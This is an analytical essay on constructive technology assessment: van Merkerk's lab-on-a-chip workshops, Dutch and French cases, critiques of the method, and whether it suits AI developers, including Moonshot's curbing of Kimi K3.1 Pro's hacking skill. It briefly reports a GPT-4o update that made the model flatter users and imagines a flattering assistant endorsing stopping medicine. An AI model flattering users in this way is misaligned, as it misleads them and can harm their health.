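The interviewer also checked whether each participant's scenario was consistent. Someone who predicted a wide range of products by 2010 but also said that doctors would resist bedside testing would have to explain how both could be true. The interviewer and participant then repeated the exercise for 2015. Van Merkerk wrote up each scenario in a page or two and returned it to the participant for approval. He collected 54 scenarios and put anonymous versions on a closed website, where participants could read what others expected.

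One participant imagined ambulance crews and family doctors in 2010 using portable instruments that measured one or a few blood values. Hospital laboratories would resist because they would lose work, and insurers would support the tests if they saved money. By 2015, a general "check-chip" would let people monitor their main health values at home. No such chip was in general use by then, but the participant had thought about who would gain or lose from one. A few interviewees were surprised that they could tell such a full story.

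### The workshops

The third step was a single-afternoon workshop, which van Merkerk held in four versions so that he could compare them. Two were only for enactors, whom he called insiders, and brought together ten scientists, eleven people from companies, two from research institutes and two business consultants. The other two mixed four scientists and six company people with five health professionals, three officials, two insurers, two venture capitalists and three people from other institutes. Fifty people took part in all, twelve or thirteen in each workshop.

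Within each pair of workshops, he varied how the discussion started. In one workshop, a participant presented a personal scenario in each of the first two rounds and the others responded. In the other, the group chose from a list of issues on which the 54 scenarios differed most, and in the second round participants proposed issues of their own. The third and fourth rounds were the same in all the workshops.

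At the mixed workshop he describes, held on 1 February 2006, thirteen people sat at computers that collected their votes and ideas. Each had three votes to distribute over ten issues. The question of what the real market would be in 2010 received eight votes, the most of any issue, and became the first topic. The question of whether self-testing was desirable at all got five, while privacy and the availability of genetic information got none.

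In the second round the group talked about how hard it was to sell anything new to the health care system, and about useful tests that no company wanted to develop. Somebody suggested forming small coalitions to develop, finance and try out such tests. In the third round they typed in more than fifty "technology options" in ten minutes. Each option combined a test with a place to use it, such as an instrument for family doctors to detect a protein that indicates a heart attack. In the last round each person picked a favourite, and everyone scored the favourites from zero to ten for feasibility and desirability. The scores appeared on a shared screen, so the group could see which ideas it considered attractive but unrealistic. The group never quite explained why doctors hardly used the good tests that already existed. The session ended with a short questionnaire.

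Nobody voted for privacy, which raises doubts about how broad the mixed workshops were. Someone from a patient-oriented organisation took part in one of them, but no patients did. Van Merkerk noticed that participants instead made claims about what patients would want. Patients might not have voted for privacy either, but everyone in the room had a professional interest in health care, business or policy, and the list they voted on came from scenarios written by people with similar backgrounds.

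### Two months later

Of those invited, 90% attended. In the questionnaire at the end of the afternoon, 98% of participants wanted some kind of follow-up and more than 70% expected the workshop to affect their work. Van Merkerk did not trust these answers, because people think more freely in a closed room away from their ordinary duties, and he expected much of the enthusiasm to disappear when they returned to those duties. He therefore relied on telephone interviews held two months later.

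In these interviews, 85% of the participants wanted to change their scenario, if only in details. About 75% said they now took more actors or more aspects into account in their work. Of this group, about 40% kept a wider watch on what was happening around them, and about a quarter, or nine or ten of the fifty participants, had changed their strategy in some way. Around half of all participants had changed their view of whom they might work with, and over 70% described the technology differently to colleagues. Nine people mentioned the importance of health insurers.

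Almost nobody had done anything new. A few participants had arranged to meet or worked further on an idea inside their own organisation, but no new action had started between enactors and selectors, the two sides that the mixed workshops were designed to bring together. One scientist had been "full of plans" on the train home, but then went back to the same research.

Van Merkerk offers several explanations. Running projects are difficult to alter, so a new idea may have to wait for the next grant proposal. People also tend to use knowledge from other professions to revise their general picture of a problem, but rely on their own profession when they have to act. Both explanations are reasonable, though they could be used to excuse almost any exercise that led to nothing. He recommended further checks after six to twelve months, which would have helped, but the only later evidence he gives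 is a telephone call in the spring of 2007, in which van den Berg said that a spin-off from the Twente group was now working with a health insurer. The trial was meant to encourage this sort of contact, but van Merkerk declined to count it as a result because he had helped to bring it about afterwards.

He also found almost no gain in anticipation, the first of Schot's criteria for a good CTA process. This may be partly because he looked for signs that participants were thinking further ahead when they revised their scenarios, and they had already done most of their looking ahead in the scenario interview before the workshop. In *Tailoring CTA for emerging technologies*, van Merkerk and Smits (2008) presented the three steps as a way to "bypass the Collingridge dilemma", but a method that hardly improves foresight seems unlikely to do that. The thesis has a more modest conclusion, that the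 dilemma remains and participants become better able to handle it.

The positive figures may be inflated, because participants were almost certainly reporting the effects of Van Merkerk's work to Van Merkerk himself. He led the workshops, writes that the CTA analyst both carried out and evaluated the trial, and mentions no independent interviewer. Participants had met him at least twice by the time of the interviews and had reason to be kind. He did press them for examples, and he repeatedly asked whether a change was due to the workshop rather than to something else that had happened since.

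The trial had no comparison group. In two months, a researcher in a young field can read new papers, go to a conference and change some detail of a forecast, so some of the 85% would probably have revised their scenarios without the workshops. The six indicators he used to judge success also overlap, as he acknowledges. He counts the 75% who took more actors or aspects into account both as people who changed their attitudes and as people who reflected on their work.

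The field was probably also an easy one for CTA. When the trial began, lab-on-a-chip scientists were already looking for ways to get their work into products, and many of them wanted a workshop with companies and insurers. The results might have been poorer in a field whose developers saw no need for outsiders. The lack of new action is more believable than the gains in awareness, since participants who wanted to please their interviewer would have exaggerated what they had done.

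### Which workshop did best

The mixed workshops did better than the insider ones. About 60% of their participants looked differently at collaboration, compared with 40% of the insiders who had chosen issues and 25% of the insiders who had heard scenarios presented. This last group did worst on most measures, and only about 40% of its members took more actors or aspects into account, compared with 75% across all four workshops. Each workshop had only twelve or thirteen people, so the gap between 25% and 40% amounts to two people, and only the larger differences deserve much attention.

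Van Merkerk went through the transcripts to find out why. In the mixed groups, participants could question the person concerned. When somebody wondered what insurers thought about paying for a new test, an insurer answered, and the discussion moved on. In one workshop, a health professional remarked that it was normally impossible to reach the right person at an insurance company. In another, a health professional explained that bedside testing would save hospitals the time between drawing blood and getting the laboratory result. Two months later, two participants still remembered this as a strong reason for hospitals to buy such devices. Among insiders, several people would guess what an absent insurer or doctor might think, but nobody could settle the matter, and the discussion drifted to other topics.

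The weakest workshop also had a quarrel. One participant presented a scenario, and another, who believed the purpose of the afternoon was to challenge scenarios, attacked it for a whole round. One side expected complex chips to revolutionise health care, while the other thought existing technology could already do what was proposed. They repeated their arguments at length, and other topics went undiscussed. The workshops that began with a list of issues had no presenter to attack. Van Merkerk therefore recommended a mixed group that chooses its own issues.

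The advice to mix the group seems sound, because both the figures and the transcripts support it. The advice on issues has much less evidence behind it. The two mixed workshops did about equally well, and if anything the one with presentations had more participants who later gave colleagues a different account. The case against presentations therefore depends mainly on a single dispute one afternoon. By Schot's standards the dispute may not have been a failure, since one of those involved afterwards understood more clearly how the prospects of simple and complex chips differed.

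Mixing enactors and selectors also had a drawback. When selectors asked whether the technology set any limits, scientists told them that nearly everything was technically possible. Van Merkerk remarks that they would have had to qualify such statements in the laboratory. The selectors, who could not check the claim, moved on to markets and payment. Enactors argued about feasibility for hours when they were among themselves.

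The most specific advice on chip design came from an insider workshop. A company representative told the scientists that the systems they were building were too complicated for any manufacturer to use easily, and urged them to make simple modules suited to mass production and to involve companies earlier. Three scientists raised the point again in their questionnaires that afternoon, and one of them intended to work more with industry.

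## What the Dutch cases changed, and the criticisms

Van Merkerk's participants left with new ideas but did almost nothing new with them. Several Dutch projects of the 1990s went further and affected what companies researched, or what a government investigated before it built something. Schot described these projects in 2001. Although he was one of CTA's main advocates and had advised one of the projects from a distance, he reported many failures.

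### Clean technology in firms

A study by NOTA, the Dutch technology assessment bureau, concluded that developers could feasibly talk to other concerned parties while designing a technology. Encouraged by this, NOTA started PRISMA to get firms to introduce cleaner technologies. Several firms began to consider the environment in their designs, and some regularly measured their environmental impact. Business organisations came to see clean production as an opportunity. The ministries responsible shifted their support from end-of-pipe devices to technologies that prevent pollution, as the founders of CTA had wanted.

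But the firms mostly took up small solutions that were easy to adopt. None developed a radical design that would have required discussions with environmental groups and users. Schot linked this to PRISMA's method, in which staff brought few new people into the design process and worked from a checklist of barriers to change that separated technical matters from social ones. This may be right, but firms tend to do the easy things first whoever is involved in the design, and Schot had no comparison group that could distinguish between the two explanations.

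### Sustainable technology, mostly without users

The Dutch government began its Sustainable Technology Programme in 1993, after it became clear that small improvements would never add up to sustainable development. Meeting consumer demand over the next fifty years would require an economy ten to fifty times more efficient in its use of the environment. Philip Vergragt, one of the programme's main initiators, explicitly conceived it as CTA, and the government promised an exchange between developers, ministries, future users and anyone else the new technologies would affect.

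In most of the projects, users and citizens took no part. The programme was meant to produce only a written plan, which firms would carry out, and businesses were the only source of lasting funds. Managers therefore felt pressure to present promising, concrete technologies that businesses would like. They also had no training in CTA and believed in technical fixes for problems they considered technical. The programme studied social and cultural questions only in a small separate section with little connection to the rest. It still persuaded several ministries and industrial firms that small steps were not always enough.

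One project did bring in users and environmental groups. It examined whether protein foods could be made appealing enough to replace meat and so relieve pressure on the environment. Several ministries, Unilever and the biotechnology company Gist Brocades supported it. Representatives of universities, supermarkets, firms, consumers, environmental organisations and ministries met three times, using a method that SWOKA, a Dutch institute for consumer research, had based on CTA. Each party described how it imagined people using the new foods, and together they negotiated the requirements for a good product. They produced a document that set minimum standards for meat substitutes, described the market and suggested next steps.

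These meetings made it clear that the developers had paid too little attention to taste and texture, and they redirected their work. Several of the firms and universities started new research programmes on the options the group had proposed. An evaluation found that participants understood each other's constraints better and planned further ahead. Members of the consumer and environmental organisations felt better able to deal with biotechnology in future.

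This is the clearest Dutch example of outsiders changing a design, but it is a modest one, since good market research might also have found that people care about taste. The group learned to meet existing wants, which is first-order learning. It never discussed food values, and it treated people's eating habits as fixed, although a new food might change them. Schot also pointed out that the whole process aimed at consensus. With only three meetings in which to agree, participants had good reason to avoid discussing why people want meat. No such meetings accompanied the research programmes that followed, so consumers and environmentalists had no organised way to comment as the products were developed.

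### The Rotterdam harbour

In April 1996 the Dutch cabinet opened a year of public debate on whether Rotterdam needed a new harbour area. The cabinet had recently forced through the Betuwelijn, an unpopular freight railway from Rotterdam to Germany, and people were accusing it of losing touch with the public. Normally the government would have drawn up a plan and then held hearings. This time a separate organisation, VERM, first collected views through public discussions, workshops, interviews and questionnaires. Nobody called the process CTA, but Schot thought it was CTA in practice because it broadened the design of a large project.

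Estimates of the space the harbour needed ran from zero to 2,000 hectares. VERM concluded that there was general agreement on a shortage of about 1,000 hectares by 2018, but the non-governmental organisations disagreed. They argued that harbour companies used their land inefficiently because expanding cost less than cleaning up polluted sites.

The cabinet decided to build, but it also ordered studies of whether some polluting activities could move out of the harbour and closer study of some of the consequences. Schot believed these studies would never have happened without the open process. VERM's report listed participants' ideas for reducing traffic and emissions, including new ferries and underground pipelines for goods. Schot also found second-order learning, since the controversy had made participants review their assumptions about the need for expansion.

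The participants were less impressed. Of those who answered a survey, 71% said citizens had little influence on the outcome. Many senior officials and industry representatives had stayed out of the open discussions and commented only afterwards. Schot and the participants could both be right, because people can learn a lot from a debate that hardly affects the decision. The new harbour area opened in 2013 with about 1,000 hectares of industrial sites, the figure that the non-governmental organisations had disputed.

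### Why NOTA turned to Parliament

By the time of the harbour debate, NOTA had largely left CTA to others. Its founding definitions of TA were so broad that almost any activity fitted, and people disagreed from the start about whom NOTA should serve. Some thought it should serve ministries or Parliament first, others wanted it to organise public debates, and others wanted it to influence technology directly through CTA. NOTA was too small to do all of this well. The 1992 evaluation settled the matter by recommending that it concentrate on Parliament and public debate. Under its new name, the Rathenau Institute, it mainly wrote reports for Parliament, set out policy options and ran consensus conferences.

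The choice made sense for a public body. Members of parliament could use its reports and defend its budget, whereas a company that improved a product after a CTA meeting had little reason to do either. But the choice left CTA without a permanent go-between in the Netherlands. Schot blamed CTA's fragility on this sort of gap, since a project such as the one on protein foods could do well and then stop.

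### The vine trial at Colmar

INRA, France's state institute for agricultural research, later went much further than the Dutch projects in letting outsiders redesign an experiment. It wanted to run an outdoor test of genetically modified (GM) vines meant to resist fanleaf virus, which is often lethal and is carried from plant to plant by small soil worms called nematodes. Growers used to fumigate the soil, but regulators had banned the chemicals. Researchers had therefore modified the rootstock, the lower part of the plant, onto which growers could graft ordinary grape varieties.

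In 1999 a satirical weekly revealed that the champagne maker Moët et Chandon was taking part in an earlier trial in Champagne, and its parent company, LVMH, destroyed the vines overnight. INRA's management then asked a team of social scientists to organise a discussion. In *Debating on scientific and technical choices*, Joly, Marris and Bertrand (2004) describe how they adapted interactive technology assessment, a related Dutch method in which a small mixed group deliberates at length. They recruited four researchers, six people who worked with vines or wine and four people with no professional connection to either. They looked for a variety of outlooks and avoided official delegates, whose organisations had already fixed their positions.

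The group met for seven days in 2002. It widened the question from a single trial to the symbolism of wine, how it is produced and the direction of research. Members agreed on a good deal but split over the trial itself. Some would accept it under strict conditions, while others opposed any open-air trial.

INRA's director had promised to answer the group's advice publicly and in writing, but not to follow it. In January 2003 INRA announced that it would go ahead with the trial. It would study only resistance to disease, and would not develop a commercial GM vine unless the wine profession clearly asked for one. A local committee would discuss the trial's design. Within two weeks, seven associations had denounced the exercise as "a programme of opinion manipulation".

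One of the seven, the farmers' union Confédération paysanne, later had a member on the local committee in Colmar, in Alsace, alongside winegrowers, a consumer association, a nature society, public authorities and a neighbour of the site. *“Interactive Technology Assessment” and Beyond* (Lemaire, Moneyron and Masson, 2010) gives the organisers' account. At the first meeting, a winegrower asked whether a nematode that bored into a modified root could pick up a gene and spread it. The researcher in charge replied that this was impossible and that the question made no scientific sense. The president of the Colmar centre, who chaired the meeting, overruled the researcher and said the committee would listen to everything and look for research that could answer it.

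As a result, workers laid a porous membrane under the plot to keep the nematodes in. Researchers also developed a way to sequence the virus in a single worm. To protect the image of Alsace wine, the committee chose a grape that nobody grows there, whose downy leaves look white in the sun. It had the flowers removed from all 1,588 plants, although only 70 of them grew on GM rootstock. Its members also asked whether genes could pass from the rootstock into the grafted part. That question looked less naive after other scientists found that grafted tobacco tissues exchange genetic material.

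The outsiders sometimes had to revise their beliefs. The committee started research on leaving infected vineyards fallow, and organic growers, who had long denied that the disease was a serious problem, asked to join. Preliminary results suggested that some of the plants they had used for decades to fight the disease helped the nematodes or the virus spread.

Most members of the committee opposed GM crops when they joined and still did seven years later. They never tried to settle the argument over GM crops, because their job was to improve the trial. In September 2009 a man sawed the tops off the vines, and the committee voted unanimously to start again. In August 2010, 65 activists pulled up the replanted vines so thoroughly that nobody could graft them again.

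In 2014 an appeal court cleared 54 of the activists. According to Decanter's *French court clears anti-GM vine protesters*, the judges found the vine trial illegal because the authorities had not properly assessed the risk to the local environment. Inserm, the medical research institute, published a statement in which French research organisations protested against the acquittal and called the partnership with the public exemplary. France's highest court overturned the acquittal in 2015, and Inf'OGM, a French monitor of GM crops, reports that a later ruling confirmed the original convictions.

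Lemaire and colleagues had a strong interest in praising their own committee, but anyone could check the details about the membrane and the white-leaved grape. The committee changed the experiment and the research around it, but it did not calm the wider conflict, and perhaps nobody should have expected it to. Marris, Joly and Rip (2008), in *Interactive Technology Assessment in the Real World*, argue that such exercises are one more arena for a controversy, not a sheltered space for ideal debate. The activists of 2010 used other arenas.

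### Who is in the room, and who has influence there

The vine committee included a consumer association and a neighbour, and most CTA exercises include fewer such members. Genus (2006), in *Rethinking constructive technology assessment as democratic, reflective, discourse*, proposed that CTA should rest on democratic principles and that its practitioners should examine what limits the role of non-experts. Some limits are plain, since experts know the vocabulary, are used to arguing in meetings, and have employers who pay for their time. Chairs also decide which remarks count as relevant, as the researcher in Colmar tried to do.

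Who attends also affects the agenda. Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019), in *Making the invisible visible*, cite findings that start-up firms and regulation dominated discussion in some CTA workshops. Lay people in other exercises discussed whether a technology was desirable and how it would affect the good life, but their conclusions rarely became plans of action. The lab-on-a-chip workshops, in which nobody voted to discuss privacy, fit this pattern.

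Schot replied that CTA should be judged by whether the design process changes, with tests of democracy as a complement. On this view, an insurer should take part because its decisions will affect the technology, even if it represents few citizens. This is a fair defense of a method that promised better design rather than fairer politics. It is much weaker when the people left out are those who will bear the harm, because the design then also lacks their knowledge.

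Organisers can partly address this, as the French team did by looking for people with no stake in wine and giving them seven days to study the subject. Outsiders do better still when they bring their own resources. Greenpeace Germany, for example, worked with scientists and a manufacturer to develop an environmentally friendly refrigerator, but it could offer money, expertise and publicity that a citizen at an afternoon workshop doesn't have.

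### Whether CTA needs values of its own

CTA leaves participants to decide what is desirable, so the method gives them no basis for judging a design wrong. Armin Grunwald, later the director of the German parliament's TA office, raised a similar problem in 1999. He argued that TA in general had a "normative deficit" because practitioners evaluated technologies without openly addressing the standards that evaluation requires. Delvenne (2017), in *Responsible research and innovation as a travesty of technology assessment?*, considered much of this diagnosis still valid.

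Lucivero and colleagues think the deficit arises because TA practitioners seldom examine their values, not because they lack them. Practitioners are morally and politically committed to including more people and settling disputes by discussion. Participants' values also get lost because developers tend to dismiss worries that can't be measured, such as whether a food is natural. Lucivero and colleagues recommend that practitioners show how participants negotiate the terms of a discussion, open those terms to debate, and state and question their own ideal of a good decision.

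Delvenne wants practitioners to go further and give up the claim to neutrality. Delvenne and Parotte (2018), in *Breaking the myth of neutrality*, add that the claim has not protected the offices that made it. Some Republicans justified closing the American Office of Technology Assessment by saying it was not neutral, although it had tried to serve both parties. In Flanders, every party except the greens approved closing the parliament's TA institute, although its work was well regarded. But an openly partisan office might have lost its funding at the first change of government. A CTA go-between has another reason for caution, because a declared opponent or supporter of GM crops could hardly have chaired the meetings in Colmar.

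In *Beyond checklists* (2015), Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek propose a different remedy, which they call ethical CTA. They note that CTA practitioners rarely mention ethics, but they do not want to give assessors a list of principles to tick off. They argue that a fixed list fails because technologies change the norms by which people judge them. For example, the contraceptive pill separated sex from having children and so contributed to the growing acceptance of same-sex relationships. An assessor who applied the norms of the 1950s to the pill would have missed this effect.

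Their main examples come from telecare, in which nurses and doctors look after patients at a distance. A nurse who cannot see a patient is less able to judge by age or ethnicity, a benefit that a search for harms would miss. Some doctors had no objection to how the equipment worked but resisted telecare because it handed part of their responsibility to a telecare centre. Some heart patients refused to use a mobile heart monitor at work or on public transport because its beeps would have revealed their illness to everyone around them. Elderly people with poor hearing could not hear the beeps. When insurers pay for telecare in place of visits, patients may have no real choice about using it.

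Kiran and colleagues draw several principles from such cases. Assessors should study how a technology affects daily life, including the lives of people who refuse it or use only parts of it. They should work alongside designers and users from within, and ask how a technology could acquire a desirable role. They should treat users as responsible for how they let a technology shape them. The assessors' findings would feed into CTA workshops that bring designers, users and non-users together.

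This would certainly have improved some exercises. For example, anyone who had watched patients hide their monitors could have told the designers to make the beep optional. But ethical CTA only partly makes up for the missing values. If people's standards change along with the technology, patients who have grown used to remote care may approve of it mainly because they have forgotten the alternative. Kiran and colleagues allow existing ethical theories to inform the discussion, but they give no rule for deciding between the theories and the new habits. They also prefer to ask how a technology should enter society rather than whether it should, which makes critics of CTA suspicious.

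### Lending legitimacy to a project already decided

In the early 1990s a German ministry that was promoting biotechnology funded an assessment of crops genetically modified to survive weedkillers. Levidow (2009), in *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology?*, uses it to show how participation can become a trap. About fifty people took part, including open opponents of the crops. Environmental groups asked the organisers to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds, but the organisers refused. The critics therefore had to prove that the crops were risky, while supporters' failure to prove any benefits would not have affected the regulatory decision.

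The environmental groups withdrew before the assessment reached its conclusions. They had spent a lot of time commenting on long expert reports, and one of their experts said that the organisers had destroyed participation "by throwing paper on top of people". Staying would have helped to legitimise the exercise, but by leaving they gave up their standing as experts. The coordinator, Wolfgang van den Daele, replied that nobody can claim scientific support in public and then refuse to have the evidence judged scientifically. This is a good answer to someone who disputes the facts, but not to someone who wanted the assessment to ask a different question.

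Levidow concluded from cases in several countries that such exercises had helped hold governments to account for how they regulated GM crops, but not for the choice to develop them. Delvenne has a similar complaint about responsible research and innovation, the European Union's newer approach. He thinks its supporters treat innovation as good in itself and strong public resistance as something to avoid.

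The German assessment was not CTA, but the criticism also applies to the French and Dutch cases. INRA went ahead with its trial after half of its group had come out against open-air trials, and Rotterdam got its harbour. Joly and colleagues replied that their exercise had given INRA no extra legitimacy, which they found "rather reassuring", but had influenced its decision. The best evidence of that influence is INRA's public promise not to develop a commercial GM vine without a mandate from the profession, which limited what it could do later. In 1987 a Danish lay panel had a more definite effect when parliament followed its recommendation to exclude animals from the national research programme on gene technology. A sponsor can therefore answer the criticism only by giving something up, and critics who are invited to take part would be sensible to ask beforehand what the sponsor will give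 up.

### The impossibility of prediction

Some sceptics think CTA is futile. The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued at an OECD workshop in Tokyo in 2000 that nobody can predict the effects of a technology, which would seem to leave CTA participants with nothing useful to discuss. Rip answered that analysts can work from the emerging irreversibilities in a field, which already favour some futures over others, and that a forecast can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong. For example, if an engineer predicts that a dyke will fail, the town can reinforce it and prevent the failure.

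Rip's second answer is correct about warnings, but if a false forecast can be a success, a useful warning and a needless scare look the same afterwards. Funders might reasonably want other evidence that CTA works, but the lab-on-a-chip trial found almost no improvement in how far ahead participants looked.

The cases are a better defence of CTA than either of Rip's answers. Outsiders who changed a design mostly did so without predicting anything. The protein developers needed to hear that taste mattered, which was already true. The winegrower in Colmar asked whether nematodes could spread genes, without forecasting that they would. Much of what CTA has delivered is existing knowledge or concern that had not reached the designers, and Rosenberg's objection does not apply to it.

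### What the more successful cases had in common

The protein project and the vine committee changed more than the other cases, and both included people who could act on the results. The food companies and universities controlled their own research budgets, and the researcher who ran the vine trial sat on the committee. In Rotterdam, the people with the most power waited until the debate was over. Joly and colleagues also thought much depended on what the sponsor had committed to and whether it could carry out its decisions.

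In both cases the outsiders' concerns also became technical tasks, such as improving a texture or containing a worm. Concerns that researchers could not turn into tasks did less well. Food values, for example, went undiscussed. Both cases also had someone who could translate between outsiders and researchers. The protein group had SWOKA's method, and Lemaire and colleagues credit much of the committee's success to its coordinator, a working biologist from Alsace who understood how winegrowers talked. Most managers in the Sustainable Technology Programme had neither the training nor the interest to do this.

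The developers needed the outsiders, too. Food companies cannot sell a meat substitute that shoppers dislike. INRA depended on outsiders even more, because its own land at Colmar was free of the virus. It had to find one grower who would admit to having the disease and give up infected soil, and another in the same area who would provide clean soil to replace it.

The cases do not show that an exercise has to be long or end in agreement. The protein group met three times and sought consensus, while the vine committee worked for seven years and never tried to agree about GM crops. The longer process raised deeper questions, but Lemaire and colleagues admit that it took considerable staff and money and might be impossible elsewhere. It also helped that Joly and colleagues expected no commercial use of the vines for twenty years, so INRA could let its committee argue for two years before anyone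 planted them.

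## Which design choices in an AI model are open to influence

The protein developers and the vine researchers were each working on one product, and it was fairly clear who would eat the food or grow the vines. A general-purpose AI model has no such obvious public. Anyone who wants to transplant CTA to the companies that build these models has to defend five premises:

1. The choices a developer makes before release shape a model's social effects and are harder to change afterwards.
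2. People can usefully discuss those effects while the choices are still open.
3. Outsiders can get enough access to take part.
4. Their results can arrive in time.
5. Developers have reason to act on the results.

The argument needs all five, although each may hold for some decisions and not for others.

The usual objections concern the last three. *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), a report from Arizona State University's Future of Being Human initiative, puts them most bluntly. It mainly argues that responsible innovation, a close relative of CTA, was not built for speed, secrecy or geopolitical rivalry. According to the cover, OpenAI's o1 model and Deep Research tool prepared the text, and Andrew Maynard, who directs the initiative, reviewed and edited it. Because an AI developer's own products drafted this critique of how society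 tries to guide AI developers, there is reason to check its facts, but the reasoning can be judged like anyone else's.

The test case is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, companies keep breakthroughs secret, and governments race one another. Consultation needs time and some openness, and both would be missing in this scenario. The Arizona report also lists real-world warning signs: technology firms had cut their ethics teams, and developers had largely ignored a 2023 letter from more than 1,000 experts asking for a pause in the largest training runs.

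Even so, it concludes only that responsible innovation is "insufficient alone", and it recommends adding treaties, international inspectors and limits on computing power. Its comparison of existing methods to a "consensus-based steering wheel" fits CTA badly, because participants in a CTA workshop do not have to agree. The other objections are more serious. Secrecy threatens the third premise, speed threatens the fourth, and rivalry threatens the fifth. But if the first two premises are false, CTA would fail even in a slow, open and cooperative industry.

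### From data to product settings

If the choices that shape a model's effects were easy to undo, there would be little need to involve people early, because they could wait until something went wrong and complain. How easy a choice is to undo depends on the stage at which the developer made it.

Choices about data and pretraining are the most expensive to undo. Staff can remove a source from the list of training data in minutes, but a model already trained on it keeps much of what it learned, and the only sure remedy is to retrain without it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. A company is unlikely to spend that much again because a patients' group has found a bad website in the data. Adding material is easier than removing it. If a model handles a small language badly, the developer can continue training it on more text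 in that language, if enough exists.

A developer may also use one pretrained model for several releases. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3". Objections to the data used to train K3 therefore also apply to K3.1 Pro.

Post-training costs less than pre-training, and developers repeat it often. OpenAI could quickly withdraw the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users because it still had the previous version. Correcting one trait without changing others is harder, because training affects many traits and testers may miss the other changes.

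A developer could revise its behaviour specification in an afternoon, but the model's behaviour changes only once the developer has trained it on the new version or, more crudely, put new standing instructions ahead of every conversation. Some parts of a specification are harder to change than they look because other businesses rely on them. Many businesses, for example, design products assuming that OpenAI's models will put the business's instructions before the user's. A consumer group that wanted users to rank higher would have to win over those businesses as well as OpenAI.

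Product features are the easiest to change. Prices, filters, age limits and conversation retention periods are settings on the company's own servers, so staff can change them without changing the model.

The choices that are hardest to undo tend to have the social effects that are hardest to see. Most people could say something useful about an assistant that flatters them, but hardly anyone could say how raising the share of computer code in its pretraining data would affect society, including most of the staff who set that share. The dilemma Collingridge described took decades to develop with the car, but a smaller version of it arises in the making of a single model.

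### Whether this softens the Collingridge dilemma

The dilemma is clearly milder for a model that stays on its developer's servers than it was for the car. The developer can see how people use the model and change it within days or weeks. It also knows more at the outset, because many people have used each new model's predecessor. In this respect developers resemble Croy's forecasters of the electric car in 1990 more than the engineers of 1908. These differences weaken the case for CTA before release but strengthen the case for CTA afterwards. Schot's advice to keep anticipating after release suits a hosted AI model better than most products of his time, which were much harder to change.

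But a design that the developer can easily change may still be closed to influence from anyone else. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a nine-week trial of Google's Gemini as a mathematics tutor in Sierra Leone. On 18 November 2025, six weeks into the trial, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro. The researchers accepted the change as realistic, since any classroom would get the latest version. Google made the change because it had a new model to release, not because of anything the teachers or students had said. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could reverse when they discovered a mistake, but here the only people who could reverse the change were far from the classrooms where someone might have noticed a mistake.

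Users also quickly come to depend on a hosted model, as the protests over the removal of GPT-4o showed. The car took decades to become that hard to withdraw. Reversing a change also doesn't help people who have already acted on the model's advice. If someone gave up a medicine because a flattering assistant praised the idea, withdrawing the update three days later may have been too late.

The first premise therefore holds fully for data, pretraining and a few structural decisions, but only partly for the other design choices. It also holds for any model whose weights people can download.

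### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot publishes the weights of its models. In October 2026, as fears grew that more autonomous AI could speed up hacking, it explained in unusual detail that it had curbed a new model's ability to attack computer systems before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, an AI-assisted summary of the announcement, explains how the model became skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot had not set out to train this skill, but it rose steadily as the company did more post-training. Staff traced it to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the later shaping of behaviour, and to security tasks among the problems on which the model practised. For the public release, Moonshot removed the security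 data from both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect of the cuts. The model received a program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program by exploiting a recently disclosed flaw. The programs included the core of the Linux operating system, and their usual defences were switched on. A version that Moonshot had trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the older K3 had solved 33.3%, and a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek 85.7%.

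The cut doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it took back only about a sixth of the 57 points that the uncut version had gained over K3. A model that can write good software has learned most of what it needs to break software, so a developer who removes the obvious material removes only part of the ability. Moonshot could have reduced the ability further by removing coding tasks too, but that would have made the product worse. The jump from K3 also shows that a predecessor can be a poor guide. Anyone who concluded from K3 that models of this family failed two exploits in three would have been badly wrong about the next release.

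Outsiders seem to have had no part in the decision, so by Schot's standard it was not CTA, and neither were the messaging company's vanishing messages. But it does show that a developer can change a particular social effect fairly late in training and report the size of the change, which is more precise than most of what the Dutch exercises achieved.

### What downloadable weights do to the dilemma

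Once Moonshot publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. Constantin notes that safety researchers consider the safeguards on open models weaker than those on closed ones. Anybody with enough computing power can also train the model further, including on the kind of material that Moonshot left out. The Collingridge dilemma returns in nearly its original form, because the developer has to decide everything before the public has used the model. It is worse than the original in one way, since governments could at least recall a dangerous car.

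In explaining its decision to release K3.1 Pro, Moonshot says it does not want its open models to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and it ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under this rule, closed models come first, so people have some time to see what a model of a given strength does while its developer can still withdraw it. Moonshot also argues that defenders benefit from open models, for example when a team checks old code that rarely gets a security review, and that such abilities should spread gradually.

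This seems a sensible rule, but whether three months is long enough depends on how quickly people fix their systems, and Moonshot's researchers are not well placed to know this. The volunteers who maintain Linux could tell them how long users take to install a fix, and a hospital's computer staff could explain why some machines go without fixes for years. These people could have discussed the three-month period before the release without understanding how Moonshot trains a model. Moonshot also left itself little time to reconsider, since it offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps from 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November.

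### Whom to invite when a model has no fixed user

Hacking is an easy subject for a meeting because the harm is specific and the people who deal with it are easy to find. Most effects of a general-purpose AI model are more diffuse. The organisers of a CTA workshop on a medical chip can invite doctors and insurers, but people may use a general-purpose model both to mark homework and to draft divorce petitions, so it is harder to decide whom to invite.

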